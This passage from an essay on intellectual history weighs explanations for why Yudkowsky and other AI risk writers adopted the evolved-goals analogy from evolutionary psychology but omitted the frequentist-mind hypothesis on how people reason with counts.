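AI risk writers could consistently accept evolved goals without accepting adaptive reasoning, but that does not explain why they did so. Each of the usual explanations implies something about what their texts should contain.

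| Explanation | What the texts should contain if it is right |
|---|---|
| The critics of the frequentist hypothesis had better evidence. | Arguments against the hypothesis, or references to its critics |
| Research on biases suited a warning that people misjudge risk. | Errors in the warnings, with successes missing or in other texts |
| A Bayesian outlook made single-event probabilities basic. | Objections to theories that give frequencies a special place |
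| Specialized mechanisms fitted badly with a theory of general intelligence. | Objections to specialization that also apply to a mechanism for frequencies |
| The writers' reading lists were older than the 1996 paper. | No use of later research on the subject |

The dates of Yudkowsky's sources cannot alone explain why he left out the frequentist-mind hypothesis. Two of his main sources, the 1982 collection on heuristics and biases and the 1992 chapter by Tooby and Cosmides, are older than the paper on frequencies, but he also drew on later work that would have led him to the hypothesis.

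A modified version fits better. Yudkowsky knew Tooby and Cosmides as theorists of evolution and culture, and learned about human judgment mostly from collections by the other side. His citations show what he read, but the idea that his reading made him overlook the hypothesis or give it little weight is conjecture.

Yudkowsky objected to extreme specialization in 2007, more than a year after he had drafted the chapter on biases, and he didn't mention frequencies. The objection also wouldn't have applied to the automatic counting of frequencies, which Cosmides and Tooby gave in 2021 as an example of the mind's general-purpose procedures. The explanation based on this objection is conjecture, and most of the evidence is against it.

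A Bayesian outlook gives a better reason to be wary of Gigerenzer. Anyone who assigns a probability to human extinction has to reject his argument that the rules of probability do not cover single events. Some readers may then have dismissed the psychological hypothesis too, since it and the statistical doctrine are both called "frequentist". But a Bayesian can consistently believe that untrained people think in counts, as Matt did on LessWrong until experimental results changed his mind. It is therefore a guess that a Bayesian outlook led other writers to ignore the hypothesis.

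The idea that Yudkowsky used bias research as a warning has more support. He stated that his chapter was meant to alert people who estimate catastrophic risks to the errors they might make. He also described the success of natural frequencies in his lesson on Bayes' rule and not in the chapter, as this explanation would predict.

He probably left out the frequentist hypothesis because he was collecting errors and looked in the literature on errors. This is conjecture about his reasons, although the chapter's purpose is clear. It would be unfair to infer that he hid the frequency research to make people look worse, since the hypothesis would have given him another reason to distrust estimates of extinction.

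Matt's retraction and Yudkowsky's defenses of the research on the conjunction fallacy contain direct statements supporting the view that the critics had better evidence. Yudkowsky's defenses explain why he trusted Kahneman and Tversky about Linda, but not why he said nothing about Cosmides and Tooby's work on the disease problem, even though he accepted that counts help with a similar problem. He never argues in his texts on the subject that the evidence for an evolved frequency mechanism is weak, though he could have made a reasonable case.

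Another explanation is that writers took only what they needed for their arguments. To argue about AI training, they needed a familiar case of an optimizing process that produced a mind with other aims, and the claim about evolved goals provides one. The frequentist hypothesis concerns how people handle counts, which doesn't help an argument about what an AI will want. If this explanation is right, evolved goals should appear in writing about AI and frequency formats in writing about how to reason, and they mostly do. Soares, for instance, needed the example of tasty food but not the rest of Tooby and Cosmides's theory.

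Pinker, by comparison, was writing about how the mind works, so both claims were relevant to him, and he took up both. The explanation from relevance is also conjecture, since no writer has said that relevance decided the matter. It also doesn't explain why the chapter on biases omits the hypothesis, which was plainly relevant there. Yudkowsky's reliance on books from the heuristics-and-biases side is the more likely cause of that omission.
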